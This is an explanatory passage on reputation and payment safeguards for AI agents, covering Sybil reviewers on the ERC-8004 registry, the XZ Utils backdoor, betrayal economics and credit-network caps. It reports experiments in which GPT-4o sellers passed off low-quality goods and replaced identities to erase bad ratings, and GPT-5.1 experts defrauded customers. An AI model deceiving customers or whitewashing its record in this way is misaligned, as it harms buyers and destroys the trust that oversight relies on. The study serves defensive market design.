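The reputation registry doesn't require a reviewer to have used the agent. Xiong and colleagues searched the evidence files attached to ratings for a payment or a reference to a particular task, and found neither in 95.4% of the files on Ethereum, 98.7% on Base and 100% on BNB Smart Chain.

Reviewers might have paid without mentioning it, so the researchers also checked payment histories on Base. Only 6.2% of reviewers had ever sent money by the method that x402, a payment protocol for agents, normally uses. The other 93.8% wrote 94.9% of the ratings. Those ratings could still be genuine, because a client could have used a free service or paid in another way. But a buyer can't distinguish such a client from somebody who never used the agent.

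An agent's average score on BNB Smart Chain also does not predict its average score on Base. For 159 agents rated on both blockchains, the two averages were uncorrelated (0.05, where 1 is perfect agreement). Part of the reason may be that reviewers on BNB Smart Chain often rate qualities such as personality, while those on Base rate risk.

So far, little money depends on these scores. Among agents on Base whose payments the researchers could identify, the median agent had received $0.70 in total. Although Xiong and colleagues point out that this is 259 times the cost of a rating, it is too little to attract most thieves. The danger would be much greater if companies used the scores to decide which agents may receive large payments.

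### Counting wallets that share a funder

The reputation registry is very exposed to Sybil attacks, in which one party poses as many. Its only rule about reviewers bans owners from rating their own agents, but the ban applies to wallets, so an owner can create another wallet, send it a few cents for fees and write a glowing review.

Those few cents are traceable. For each reviewer, Xiong and colleagues found the wallet that had first sent it money, then the wallet that had first funded that one, and so on. If several reviewers' chains of funding led back to the same wallet, the researchers flagged them all as probable Sybils and removed their ratings.

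| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers flagged | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Ratings written by flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left after removal | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

Another table in the paper gives slightly different figures for the last row (15.5%, 72.3% and 89.4%). With either set of figures, most rated agents on Ethereum keep at least one rating, while most on the other two blockchains lose their whole record.

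### Does shared funding prove common control?

A shared funding source doesn't by itself show that reviewers are dishonest. Customers of a cryptocurrency exchange may all receive their first money from the exchange's wallet, and a platform may fund wallets for its users. The researchers excluded funding from smart contracts (programs on the blockchain) because it often comes from shared infrastructure. However, they don't report excluding exchanges' ordinary wallets, and they don't estimate how many honest reviewers they flagged.

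Their main check was to look at how linked wallets behaved, and they describe one group on each blockchain:

- On Ethereum, nine wallets with one funder wrote 90 ratings of just three agents. Nearly 89% of the scores were 100.
- On BNB Smart Chain, 20 wallets with one funder wrote 21,863 ratings of 312 agents, including 6,295 in a single day. The score was 70 in 73% of them.
- On Base, one operator funded 80 wallets through a contract. Each gave a score of 100 to ten agents, and 79 of them never did anything again.

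Independent customers are unlikely to have produced these patterns. The second group wrote about three-quarters of all ratings on BNB Smart Chain, so the finding for that blockchain would hold even if many of the other flags were wrong. The Base group is weaker support for the 90.6% figure, because the flagging method leaves out wallets funded through contracts.

Another result makes the Base figure harder to interpret. Flagged reviewers wrote 92.6% of the ratings with a claimed proof of payment and 92.6% of those with no evidence. Xiong and colleagues conclude that the claims are worthless because nobody verifies them. Yet they traced 668 of the claims to real payments into the escrow account of a marketplace for agents' services. One operator might have been paying its own agents, but if the payers were real customers whose wallets shared a funder, the method flagged many honest reviewers.

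Common control of wallets also doesn't prove intent to deceive. A monitoring service that tests thousands of agents might use many wallets and give similar scores. Liu likewise warns that ratings concentrated in a few wallets don't prove malice. Among agents that still had some ratings after the flagged ones were removed, the flagged ratings had raised the median score by 11 points on Ethereum, which looks like promotion. They had lowered it by about 9 points on BNB Smart Chain and made almost no difference on Base.

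For a buyer, the distinction matters less. Twenty wallets with one operator provide one opinion, whether or not it is honest.

### Leaving the filtering to others

The designers knew about Sybil attacks. They wrote in their drafts that the standard is meant to make ratings public in a common format, and that they expect other services to judge the reviewers and calculate scores. An advantage of this design is that outsiders can examine the raw data, which they usually can't do with a shopping site's ratings. Xiong and colleagues could trace the suspicious wallets only because the records are public.

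Some services have begun this filtering. Quicknode's *ERC-8004 Explorer* counts only ratings with approved tags and discards values outside 0 to 100. That prevents the −280 attack but not a series of fake 100s. RNWY checks the age of each reviewer's wallet, on the theory that an attacker can't easily fake it. But an attacker could create wallets now and use them in a year, or buy old ones.

Xiong and colleagues reply that the reviewer-rating systems the designers expected don't yet exist, and that any such system would have to start from the same poor data. The second point is stronger, because discarding bad ratings doesn't supply evidence that nobody recorded. For most rated agents on Base, removing all the flagged ratings would leave nothing to score.

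### Making false ratings more expensive

The researchers recommend that the next version of the standard give each tag a fixed unit and range and include one standard tag for an overall rating. The summary function should use a median or a trimmed average, which leaves out the most extreme values. It should also limit each reviewer's influence, since one wallet on Base had rated the same agent 1,181 times. These changes would make scores easier to compare and stop the simplest attacks, but an attacker could still get around the limit on each reviewer by using many wallets.

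A more important proposal is to require each rating to refer to a payment or task that the registry can verify. A dishonest seller could still pay itself through a fake customer, but it would lose the fees. If a marketplace charged 5% (an invented rate), $1,000 of fake sales would cost $50. That is a small sum, but it is far more than a fraction of a cent, and it rises with the volume of fake sales. Xiong and colleagues would build on this by weighting ratings by the amount paid, or by making reviewers deposit a stake that they lose if someone successfully disputes the rating, which would require somebody to judge the disputes.

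They also suggest limiting the combined influence of wallets funded by the same source. This would hurt honest customers of a large exchange, who might all share one limit. An attacker could avoid the limit by funding each wallet from a different source.

The Ethereum team has given the researchers feedback on these findings but hasn't yet adopted the proposals. ERC-8126, a related proposal on Ethereum's site, would add five kinds of security verification and a risk score from 0 to 100 to agents registered under ERC-8004. Outside blockchains, *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (Chard, 2026) presents Cairn, a platform where agents rate tools and services and attach evidence. Cairn gives older ratings less weight and treats scores based on few ratings with caution.

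### Tying wallets to accountable principals

Sybil attacks work because wallets are almost free to create. People and companies are much harder to create in bulk, so a more thorough remedy is to link every wallet to a verified principal and count only one rating per principal for each agent. If the 20 wallets on BNB Smart Chain belonged to one principal, their 21,863 ratings would shrink to at most 312. Verification would also make it harder for a principal to escape a bad record by registering a new agent (whitewashing), and it would give cheated buyers someone to sue.

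Agent Name Service's *Verifiable identity for AI agents* describes draft specifications that tie an agent to a domain name and a certificate. This proves control of the domain, but an attacker can buy many domains. Constantin's *Vint Cerf wants to give AI agents an identity* (2026) reports that Cerf, who helped design the internet, has joined a project to show who is responsible for each agent.

Verifying people's identities would require a trusted body, and ERC-8004 was meant to work without one. It is also unclear who could require verification. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) note that agents on the open internet have no central governing authority, and list identity standards among the remaining gaps.

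Public ratings also reduce privacy. In *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, Flanagan (2026) asks what identifying agents means for the people they act for. Public ratings could affect these people considerably, because a company's reviews of its suppliers would show competitors what it buys and from whom. A verifier could reduce this problem by confirming that each reviewer is a different principal without publishing their names.

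Reyzelman (2026) argues in *Intent, Not Identity* that knowing who an agent is doesn't determine whether to let it in. A verified company name would give Harrow's customer someone to pursue if the new supplier's paper never arrived, but its purchasing agent would still need ratings from real customers, or a limit on how much it could lose to this seller, before paying in advance.

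## When an agent gains by betraying its reputation

Suppose the company that buys from Harrow Paper could discard every fake rating, and the new supplier still had 50 good reviews from real customers. If each review was for an order of about $200, the supplier could gain far more by keeping the advance payment for a $20,000 order and disappearing. It may have filled the first 50 orders honestly to attract the large one.

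Sobel's *A Theory of Credibility* (1985) models someone who must decide whether to trust another person whose motives are unknown. In the model, people can demonstrate reliability only through their actions, so they have a reason to build a reputation by behaving reliably. In some situations, they can then gain by exploiting that reputation.

### Two years of useful work on XZ Utils

XZ Utils is free compression software that many versions of Linux include. According to *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024), somebody using the name Jia Tan sent the project a harmless patch in October 2021 and then kept sending useful ones. In 2022, other accounts complained about slow progress and urged the unpaid maintainer, Lasse Collin, to hand over control. These accounts were probably fake, since many of their email addresses appear nowhere else online. By the end of the year, Jia Tan could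 add code directly, and The Intercept (2024) reports that nobody else had to approve it.

In February 2024, Jia Tan hid a backdoor in the project's test files. The backdoor let the attacker run any command on an affected machine without logging in. Andres Freund, a software developer, discovered it the following month, after it had reached test versions of Debian and Fedora, two widely used versions of Linux.

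An autonomy tier based on track record would have promoted Jia Tan as well, because the work was real and mostly good. Reviewing every change would have helped but might not have been enough. In June 2023, Collin himself reworked a speed improvement from another unknown contributor, and the backdoor later relied on that change. When the attack failed, the attacker lost about two years of work and a pseudonym.

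### When betrayal pays

Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, turn this problem into a calculation. In their model, an agent earns a fee on the business it handles, and a better reputation brings it more business. In each period, it can either do the work honestly or take a share of the money its customers have entrusted to it. An agent that cheats can then whitewash its record by taking a new identity. In simplified form, cheating pays when:

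immediate gain > income lost by restarting + cost of a new identity + forfeited stake

Suppose an agent earns $100 a week and has a weekly discount factor of 0.99, which means that it values a dollar next week at 99 cents today. All its future income is then worth 100 / (1 − 0.99) = $10,000. If cheating led to permanent exclusion, the agent would have to gain more than that to come out ahead. But if it can get a new identity for free, and earns nothing for 20 weeks before returning to $100 a week, it loses only:

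100 × (1 − 0.99^20) / (1 − 0.99) ≈ $1,821

| What follows the betrayal | Cheating pays if the gain exceeds |
|---|---|
| Permanent exclusion | $10,000 |
| A free new identity and 20 weeks without income | $1,821 |
| A free new identity and 4 weeks without income | $394 |
| A free new identity, 20 weeks without income and a forfeited $2,000 stake | $3,821 |

An agent with a long record can sometimes cheat a customer and carry on under the same name, because one bad review may do it little harm. Gatta and colleagues found that cheating was generally worthwhile in more situations when the agent kept part of its reputation than when it had to start again. *The Confidence Game* (2026) models agents that may overstate their confidence to win work. In this model, the more a user trusts an agent, the more readily the user blames a failure on bad luck.

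A better reputation also gives the agent more to steal. It raises the income that the agent would lose by cheating, but customers entrust it with more money as well. When reputation changes slowly and there is no stake, Gatta and colleagues show that the temptation to cheat grows with reputation if:

share of entrusted money the agent can take > fee rate / (1 − discount factor)

In one of the paper's numerical examples, the agent can steal 70% of the money it handles in a period, charges a 6% fee and has a discount factor of 0.9 per period. The discounted value of its honest fees is 60% of the money it handles per period, which is less than it could steal, so temptation grows as a better reputation brings it more money. If the agent handles $10,000 per period, its honest fees are worth $6,000 in total and it could steal $7,000. At $100,000, the fees are worth $60,000 and it could steal $70,000,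 so the gain from cheating rises from $1,000 to $10,000, ignoring whatever it earns after restarting. With a discount factor of 0.95, the fees would be worth 120% of the money handled per period, and a better reputation would make the agent less tempted.

These values are illustrative, but in any scheme that rewards a good record with wider permissions, each promotion may make betrayal more attractive to an agent that cares little about the future.

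### An online market run by language models

*Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested how language models behave when cheating is profitable. In each run, ten sellers and ten buyers, all using GPT-4o, traded for ten rounds. Sellers could make high-quality or low-quality goods and advertise them as either. Buyers discovered the true quality only after paying, and then gave the seller a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. All prices were fixed.

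| What the seller does | Seller's profit per unit | Buyer's gain per unit |
|---|---|---|
| Sells high quality honestly | $4 | $4 |
| Sells low quality honestly | $1 | $1 |
| Sells low quality as high quality | $6 | −$4 |

After the first few rounds, a seller could also use its turn to replace its identity, which erased its ratings.

The researchers measured intentions by interviewing every seller in every round. They kept the interviews out of the sellers' memory so that the questions wouldn't affect later behaviour. Each question described an opportunity and offered two answers, one exploitative and one not.

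| Opportunity | Exploitative answers |
|---|---|
| The market is about to close | 100% |
| A new identity would erase bad reviews | 63.4% |
| The market has just opened and nobody has ratings | 43.4% |
| Low prices would build a reputation quickly | 23.2% |
| Bad ratings take time to appear | 16.2% |

For the first row, Lei and colleagues asked sellers to imagine that this was the final round and that their reputation was about to be deleted, then asked whether they would switch to low quality to maximise profit. They conclude from the answers that every seller planned to cheat at the end. The wording doesn't quite support this, because sellers were choosing in a hypothetical situation and the question included the motive. For the second row, they told every seller that it had many bad reviews because of its past fraud, whether or not this was true. The fourth row concerns price cuts, which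 sellers in this market couldn't make.

The sellers' actions are better evidence than their interviews. In an average run, they listed 131.6 low-quality units as high quality, or 26.2% of all the units they listed. They also replaced their identities 10.6 times, which is about once per seller and in about 11% of their turns. They therefore cheated and whitewashed much less often than the interviews alone would suggest, although the 11% isn't directly comparable to the 63.4% from the interviews because many sellers presumably didn't have the terrible record that the question described.

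There are also signs that sellers cheated more near the end, as expected. When sellers explained their decisions to sell fakes, deception came up more often in rounds 8 to 10. Human sellers show a similar pattern. Lei and colleagues cite a 2010 study of eBay by Cabral and Hortaçsu, in which negative feedback rose by 44% before sellers left.

Even so, the sellers cheated far less than would have been most profitable. Buyers bought every unit on offer, so bad ratings never reduced a seller's sales. With a budget of $18 per round, a seller could make $54 from nine fakes or $16 from four high-quality units sold honestly. The most profitable strategy was to sell only fakes from the first round, and the researchers had told the sellers that profit was their sole objective. GPT-4o may have cheated less because its instructions also said that a higher rating might attract more buyers. The simulation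 can't show whether ratings that do affect sales would deter cheating.

### What a stake changed

In a second version of the market, sellers could back a claim about quality with a stake, which Lei and colleagues call a warrant. The stake for a high-quality claim was $8. A buyer could challenge the claim for $1, and a seller caught cheating lost the stake, which turned the $6 profit into a $2 loss. If buyers challenge a fraction p of the fakes, cheating earns an average of 6 − 8p dollars, which is less than the $4 earned by selling honestly when p is more than one quarter.

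| Average per run | Ratings only | Ratings and stakes |
|---|---|---|
| Fakes sold | 45.8 | 14.0 |
| Genuine high-quality units sold | 216.0 | 364.6 |
| Sellers' total profit | $1,234 | $1,625 |
| Buyers' total gain | $776 | $1,485 |

Stakes made both sides better off, because each honest high-quality sale creates $8 of value and each fake creates only $2. But stakes were optional. A seller could still have sold fakes without one and kept the whole $6, so the improvement depended partly on GPT-4o offering stakes.

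The researchers also sent sellers messages about rising fees, a price war or an urgent loan payment. With stakes, the number of fakes fell from 7.4 to zero under the fee message and from 9.6 to 1.0 under the loan message, but only from 9.8 to 8.0 under the price-war message.

Oddly, all three ratings-only markets had far fewer fakes under pressure than the 45.8 recorded without pressure. Sellers could message each other in the pressure tests, which may have made a difference. The 45.8 is also only about a third of the 131.6 fakes in the first experiment, and the paper doesn't explain the gap. Because each condition had only five runs and the counts varied so much between experiments, the direction of the main result is more believable than its size.

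*LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026) tested a newer model, GPT-5.1, in a market for expert services. Customers couldn't tell whether they needed an expensive treatment or a cheap one. In some markets, which ran for 16 rounds, customers could recognise experts who had treated them before, but this had only small, inconsistent effects on fraud. The experts' instructions mattered much more. Experts with no stated objective, or a selfish one, kept defrauding customers, while those told to value everyone's total benefit rarely did.

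Both experiments make reputation look weaker than it may be in practice, because the agents knew how many rounds there would be. In theory, an agent has no reason to protect its reputation in the last round, so it has no reason to in the round before, and so on back to the start. A market with no fixed end gives agents more reason to protect their reputations.

### What honest newcomers pay

Whitewashing also hurts agents that have never cheated, because nobody can tell them apart from cheats who have just changed their names. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) models a large community in which players meet at random and either cooperate or cheat. If identities are permanent, players can punish anyone who cheats, and nearly everyone cooperates. But a cheat can return as a newcomer if new identities are free.

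Cooperation can survive if established players cheat newcomers often enough to make starting over unattractive. Friedman and Resnick call this paying dues. They prove that if players occasionally make mistakes, no other stable arrangement produces significantly more cooperation. If 10% of players leave in each period, their formula implies that established players must cheat newcomers in about 58% of encounters. The average payoff is then about 5% lower than with full cooperation.

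In the earlier example, too, a 20-week wait without income deters an agent from stealing less than $1,821 but costs every honest new agent $1,821. Extending the wait to 40 weeks would raise both figures to about $3,310.

An entry fee has a similar drawback, and it affects poor newcomers most. In Friedman and Resnick's example, wealthy players value money one hundredth as much as poor players do. Cheating once gains a player one unit, so the fee has to be more than 100 to deter the wealthy. Poor players gain only about 10 units from a lifetime of cooperation, so they would never join.

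A stake is fairer because an honest agent gets it back. Deterring a $5,000 theft in the earlier example would require a stake of about $3,179, on top of the $1,821 the agent loses by restarting. If locking up money costs the agent 0.1% a week (about 5% a year), the stake costs it roughly $3 a week. At 1% a week, the stake would cost $32, nearly a third of the agent's income. Honest work would then be worth less to the agent, so the stake would have to rise to about $3,890 to deter the same theft.

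In Gatta and colleagues' model, a larger stake also makes honest agents put less effort into their work, because extra business becomes less profitable. They therefore recommend the smallest stake that prevents cheating. The model assumes that a cheat always loses the stake. If misconduct can be proved only half the time, the stake has to be twice as large. Friedman and Resnick point out that stakes, unlike entry fees, need a central authority to decide who has misbehaved.

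### Limiting what an agent can take

The other way to make betrayal unprofitable is to reduce the immediate gain. If the agent in the example can never take more than $1,821 at once, it has no financial reason to cheat, even without a stake. If its $100 a week is a 5% commission, it handles $2,000 a week, and holding all of that at once would make cheating profitable. Customers could prevent this by releasing the money in two instalments and checking the first job before paying for the second.

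The limit should depend on what the agent would lose by restarting, so it should often grow more slowly than the agent's reputation. If the agent's income doubles to $200 a week, it would lose about $3,642 by restarting, so the limit could double too. If its rating rises from 90 to 99 but its income stays the same, the limit shouldn't change. Honest newcomers still lose something, because they can't take large jobs at first. Friedman and Resnick consider such slow starts less efficient than dues, because small jobs waste opportunities while dues at least benefit the established players. But unlike dues, a slow start also limits the damage from a newcomer that never cared about future income.

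Another option is to delay when a deal becomes final. Reid and colleagues suggest cancellation periods for high-value commitments, though they note that these work only at human speed. An agent that moves the money on within seconds would be hard to stop this way.

None of these calculations would have worked for XZ Utils. Jia Tan had no income from the project to lose through a ban, and access to many computers could be worth far more to an attacker than any plausible stake. When the possible gain is this large, a good record should not earn anyone unreviewed access.

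Friedman and Resnick propose making identities hard to replace without making them public. A trusted intermediary would give each person one pseudonym per community. It could certify the pseudonym without seeing it by using a blind signature, a cryptographic method that works like signing a letter through a sealed envelope lined with carbon paper. In their model, this restores nearly full cooperation without dues. For AI agents, the intermediary would have to issue pseudonyms to principals, because a principal could otherwise create a new agent for every fraud.

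### Agents without lasting interests

All these deterrents work only if the cheat cares about the future. Many agents exist for only one task, so they have no later income to protect. Their discount factor is effectively zero, and even permanent exclusion harms their principals rather than them.

Requiring the principal to post a stake works well if the principal planned the betrayal, because the party that decides to cheat also loses the stake. If the agent cheats against its principal's wishes, a stake can help only indirectly, by giving the principal a reason to choose a better model or supervise it more closely. In a prompt injection attack, the attacker gets the money and the principal loses the stake, so the stake doesn't deter the attacker.

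In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue that the law will sometimes have to deter AI agents directly, because principals can't control everything their agents do. A penalty would then have to fall on a lasting entity with stable goals, which is hard to identify when agents can copy themselves, merge and disappear. They propose the "A-corp", a company that humans own and AI systems run. It would hold its own money and computing power, and could act only with a secure digital certificate. If it caused harm, it would pay damages from resources that its AI managers needed for their own goals. Arbel and colleagues expect badly run A-corps to go bankrupt, leaving those whose managers have consistent goals and respond to penalties.

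This could make deterrence possible, but only if the managers' goals extend beyond the next large gain. A manager that could achieve its goal with one theft would have little reason to care what happened to the company afterwards. The proposal would also give AI systems assets to protect, and an agent that wants nothing after its task ends may be safer in other ways.

The market simulations suggest a more limited kind of deterrence. GPT-4o sold fewer fakes when it could lose a stake, even though it owned no money and had no life outside the simulation. The penalty reduced the profit it was instructed to maximise. A penalty can therefore deter an agent while the agent pursues a goal that the penalty would harm. If planted text replaces that goal, the penalty may no longer deter the agent, but a limit on transfers would still hold.

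## AgentValve and payments limited by lines of credit

A company that has never dealt with a seller has little basis for setting a limit on transfers to it. Zhang, Luo and Kate (2026) propose *AgentValve*, a blockchain payment system for agents that derives the limit from the experience of parties the buyer already trusts. It looks for chains of parties that connect the buyer to the new paper supplier, each satisfied with its past purchases from the next, and refuses any payment larger than those chains can support. It does not give the supplier a score.

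These chains form a credit network, a graph in which each link records how much one party is willing to lose to another. *Liquidity in Credit Networks* (Dandekar, Goel and colleagues, 2010) describes a version in which people pay with IOUs. Suppose Ann accepts up to $10 of Bob's IOUs, and Bob accepts up to $10 of Carol's. Carol can then buy something for $8 from Ann, whom she has never met, by giving Bob an IOU while Bob gives one to Ann. If Carol disappears, Bob loses $8 and Ann loses nothing, because only people who gave Carol credit can lose money.

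### From spam to eBay fraud

*Ostra* (Mislove, Post and colleagues, 2008) uses a credit network to limit spam. When someone emails a stranger, Ostra finds a chain of friends between them and reserves one credit on every link. If the recipient marks the message as unwanted, the sender's side of each link loses that credit. A spammer soon uses up the credit on their links to real friends. Opening more accounts doesn't help, because every chain from those accounts to a stranger still passes through one of the same friendships.

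Post, Shah and Mislove adapted the method to online shopping in *Bazaar* (2011). They cite an eBay user who opened 260 accounts, invented positive feedback and stole over $717,000 from more than 5,000 people. In Bazaar, a successful purchase creates a link between buyer and seller worth the purchase price. Before each new purchase, Bazaar checks whether all the chains of links between the buyer and seller can together cover the price, and flags the purchase if they can't.

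In a test on 90 days of feedback from eBay's British site, Bazaar wrongly flagged 1.1% to 4.7% of good purchases, depending on the category. Post and colleagues also estimate that it would have flagged 36% of purchases that led to negative feedback. Both figures probably make Bazaar look better than it is. The first excludes users with fewer than five transactions, who have the fewest links, and Post and colleagues calculated the second by adding up each seller's good and bad sales instead of running the system.

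AgentValve takes most of its rules from Bazaar. The main difference is that it replaces Bazaar's marketplace operator, who must see every sale, with a program on a public blockchain, where many payments may compete for the same credit at once.

### Paying a new supplier through Harrow

Suppose the company has paid Harrow Paper $1,200 and rated the purchase positively, which created a link of $1,200 from the company to Harrow. When Harrow ran short of stock, it bought $500 of paper from the new supplier and also rated the purchase positively. The company's agent now tries to pay this supplier $400 in advance.

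The agent first needs a route. Software outside the blockchain searches for one, because searching the whole network on the blockchain would be expensive. The AgentValve program only checks the route it receives, so it refuses a faulty route instead of making a bad payment. A large payment can be split among several chains.

If the route has enough credit, the program sends the $400 to the supplier and reserves $400 on both links in a single step. The agent's later feedback determines what happens to the reserved credit.

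| Available credit | Company to Harrow | Harrow to supplier | Company to supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the payment | $1,200 | $500 | none |
| Waiting for feedback | $800 | $100 | none |
| After positive feedback | $1,200 | $500 | $400 |
| After neutral feedback, or none by the deadline | $1,200 | $500 | none |
| After negative feedback | $800 | $100 | none |

The $20,000 advance payment from the earlier example would fail because Harrow's link to the supplier can carry only $500. The limit holds only if the agent has no other way to send money.

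Harrow never handles the $400. If the paper doesn't arrive, the company loses the money and Harrow loses only some credit towards a supplier it may no longer want to use. In the IOU network, Harrow would have borne the loss. AgentValve therefore gives Harrow less reason to be careful about whom it rates positively.

The company also doesn't set its own limit on losses. Ten well-rated invoices of $1,200 would create a $12,000 link to Harrow, even if the company would never risk that much at once. The commands described in *AgentValve* don't include one for setting a lower limit.

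### Why extra identities don't raise the limit

Zhang and colleagues illustrate their central guarantee with a small network. Two links, each with a capacity of 10, run from honest parties to an attacker's accounts. The attacker can open any number of other accounts and give the links between them a capacity of 1,000, but honest parties still have at most 20 at risk.

A line through the network can separate the honest parties from all the attacker's accounts. The links that cross this line are called a cut in graph theory. Any route from an honest buyer to the attacker must use at least one of these links, so a payment of 2 reserves at least 2 of their credit. After ten such payments, the links have no credit left, and the program refuses the eleventh. The limit is the same whether the ten payments went to one account or ten, and it doesn't rise if the attacker has another 10,000 accounts.

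In general:

money at risk ≤ available credit + reserved credit, on the links from honest parties to the attacker

AgentValve applies the same check to every payment, and the limit holds wherever the attacker's accounts are, so nobody needs to work out which accounts belong to the attacker. The ERC-8004 researchers, by contrast, had to guess which wallets had the same owner, and may have flagged honest reviewers by mistake.

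The researchers tested this on a network built from Ethereum transactions between January and August 2026. They treated five parts of the network as attackers and added up to 10,000 false identities to each. The amount at risk grew in proportion to the number of identities under two schemes that simply added up positive feedback, but stayed the same under AgentValve. Since the proof already guarantees the AgentValve result, the test is mainly evidence that the software implements the rules correctly.

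### Losses that add up over time

The limit of 20 applies at any one moment, not to total losses. If the defrauded buyers complain, the credit disappears and the attacker needs new links to continue. If they don't notice the fraud before the deadline, the program restores the credit and the attacker can take another 20. Five rounds would cost honest buyers 100. A buyer will notice if paper never arrives, but may not notice that a market analysis is wrong until much later. A longer deadline would help, but it would tie up credit for longer after every purchase that nobody rates.

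Even a buyer who notices may not complain, because in the table above negative feedback costs the company $400 of its own credit with Harrow, while neutral feedback costs nothing. Post and colleagues present this as an advantage because it discourages false complaints, but it discourages true ones just as much. The AgentValve proofs assume that honest parties report honestly.

A seller can also earn credit through good work and then cheat its customers. The supplier with 50 well-rated orders of $200 would have up to $10,000 of credit. This limit is better than letting it take $20,000, but it could still steal as much as it had ever earned from those customers. In the earlier example, any theft above $1,821 was profitable, and a single week of well-rated sales, worth $2,000, could give the agent more credit than that.

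### Exhausting honest credit with false complaints

An attacker can also do damage as a buyer, because negative feedback destroys credit on every link of a route. To start a route, the attacker needs a link from its own account to an honest party. If it could create such links for free, it could destroy credit without limit, so AgentValve creates one only when the attacker has paid an honest party and rated the purchase positively.

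Suppose routes may have at most six links. The attacker pays an honest seller $100, leaves positive feedback and gets a link worth $100. It then sends $100 along a six-link route through honest parties to another of its own accounts, and complains about the purchase. The first and last links connect the attacker's accounts to honest parties. The four links in between each lose $100, so honest parties lose $400 of credit. The attacker has spent only $100, because the second payment went to its own account.

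Zhang and colleagues prove a general limit:

honest credit destroyed ≤ (maximum route length − 1) × amount the attacker has paid to honest parties

Here the limit is 5 × $100 = $500, because every route must start with a link the attacker paid for, which leaves at most five others, and a complaint uses up that first link too. The paper also gives a tighter limit for routes of three or more links, which subtracts two links instead of one and matches the $400 in the example. An attacker who complained about an honest seller at the end of the route would destroy $500 of credit but would have paid honest parties $200 in total.

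The damage was smaller on the Ethereum network because many routes contained a link too small to carry the full amount. With routes of up to eight links, five simulated attackers destroyed an average of 3.6 times what they had paid.

An attack may also cost much less than the amount paid. The attacker receives goods or services for its first $100, and the link remains even if the seller refunds the money after the positive rating. The formula therefore limits damage per dollar of recorded payments but doesn't set a minimum cost for the attack.

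An attacker can block honest buyers from using routes without making a complaint. It can reserve credit along a route, stay silent until the deadline, and reserve the same credit again as soon as the program releases it. Its own link survives each time, so it can repeat this indefinitely. Short routes reduce the effect, but Zhang and colleagues leave a fuller solution to future work.

### Whether credit reaches useful sellers

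The Ethereum network contains 1,055 owners of registered agents and 1,628 links between them. The median link is worth about $12. The researchers counted every past transfer between owners as a satisfied purchase, which is generous because the records don't show what the payments were for. Even so, only 1.8% of possible buyer–seller pairs are connected by any chain of links.

They then tried 100 small payments, none larger than the median link, between pairs that did have a chain. In 44 cases, the network didn't have enough credit to carry the payment by any combination of routes. The limits on routes blocked others:

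| Longest chain allowed | Most chains per payment | Payments that went through |
|---|---|---|
| 2 links | 1 | 13% |
| 6 links | 4 | 41% |
| 10 links | 8 | 50% |

If these results are typical of connected pairs, fewer than 1% of all pairs could make even a $12 payment. This figure overstates the problem for real buyers because they don't choose sellers at random, and 87% of the transfers in the data repeated an earlier pairing. But buyers need the least help with sellers they already know. Allowing longer routes would connect more strangers but would also let each false complaint do more damage.

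A larger market could work much better. In a simulated network of 8,192 agents with six links each, 85% of payments went through at the middle setting in the table, and all of them went through at the last setting.

Real networks don't necessarily grow so evenly. *Mind Your Credit* (Moreno-Sanchez, Modi and colleagues, 2017) studied Ripple, a credit network that people use for real payments. Losing ten well-connected wallets could have cut off about 112,000 of the network's roughly 181,000 wallets. One faulty hub prevented owners from withdrawing about $4.9 million. The Ethereum network also depends heavily on a few links. Removing the most important one disconnected 12% of the pairs that a chain had connected, and removing five disconnected 30%. An attacker who exhausted those links could do far more harm than the amount of lost credit suggests. A broken hub in AgentValve wouldn't trap anyone's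 money, though, because payments go straight to the seller.

### The price of each check

Zhang and colleagues put the cost of a common payment, where the buyer has a direct link to the seller, at $0.04 to $0.21, depending on Ethereum's fees. At the same fees, a payment through a single chain of four links would cost about $0.07 to $0.36, and leaving feedback would add $0.01 to $0.07.

These amounts are negligible for a $400 paper order but not for most of what agents buy. *Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) reports a median of $0.01 across 66 million payments made through x402, the payment protocol for agents. Checking such a payment with AgentValve would cost 4 to 21 times as much as the payment itself. A cheaper blockchain would lower this cost, since posting an ERC-8004 rating costs about a twentieth as much on Base as on Ethereum.

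Anduin avoids the extra charge by using payments that have already happened. It starts from the sellers a buyer already uses, finds their other customers, and ranks sellers by how much money connects them to the buyer through those customers. To raise a fake seller's rank, an attacker has to spend real money at the sellers the buyer already uses. In a test with 813 buyers, reaching the top of everyone's list would have cost $8,259, compared with $358 under an ordinary rule that counts shared customers. But Anduin only recommends sellers and doesn't limit how much a buyer can lose to one, so it could help an agent choose a supplier but couldn't replace AgentValve's cap.

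### How newcomers get credit

A new seller has no satisfied customers and therefore no links. AgentValve lets it buy one from a "TrustRoot", an account that the system's founders chose as trustworthy. A $100 link costs a nonrefundable $100 fee. A fraudster who pays $100 for the chance to steal $100 gains nothing unless the victims fail to complain in time. Honest newcomers pay the same fee, which is the drawback of entry fees that Friedman and Resnick identified.

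Bazaar makes entry easier for honest newcomers. Friends can vouch for a newcomer by risking some of their own links, or the newcomer can deposit money and get it back later if they haven't cheated anyone. *Unsecured Lending via Delegated Underwriting* (Estevez, 2026) requires every new borrower to find a sponsor, who gives up part of their own borrowing limit and loses it if the newcomer defaults. This gives sponsors good reason to choose carefully, but a capable seller without connections may never find a sponsor.

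New buyers in AgentValve can make a first payment through a TrustRoot without a link of their own. They depend entirely on the TrustRoot's judgement, and a dishonest TrustRoot could direct its credit to an accomplice. The proofs assume that every TrustRoot is honest. Estevez makes a similar assumption about the accounts that start the lending network, and calls it the strongest assumption in the design. AgentValve doesn't need a central operator to approve each payment, but someone still has to decide whom everyone trusts at the start.

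### Harm beyond the payment

AgentValve measures risk by the price paid. If the company pays an agent $5 to translate a customer list, the payment uses $5 of credit, even though the agent could sell the list and cause thousands of dollars of damage. A seller that delivers faulty code could also cost the buyer far more than its fee. A larger reserve, like insurance, wouldn't make a leaked list private again, so the company also has to limit the data it shares with the agent.

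## One refund agent under each scheme

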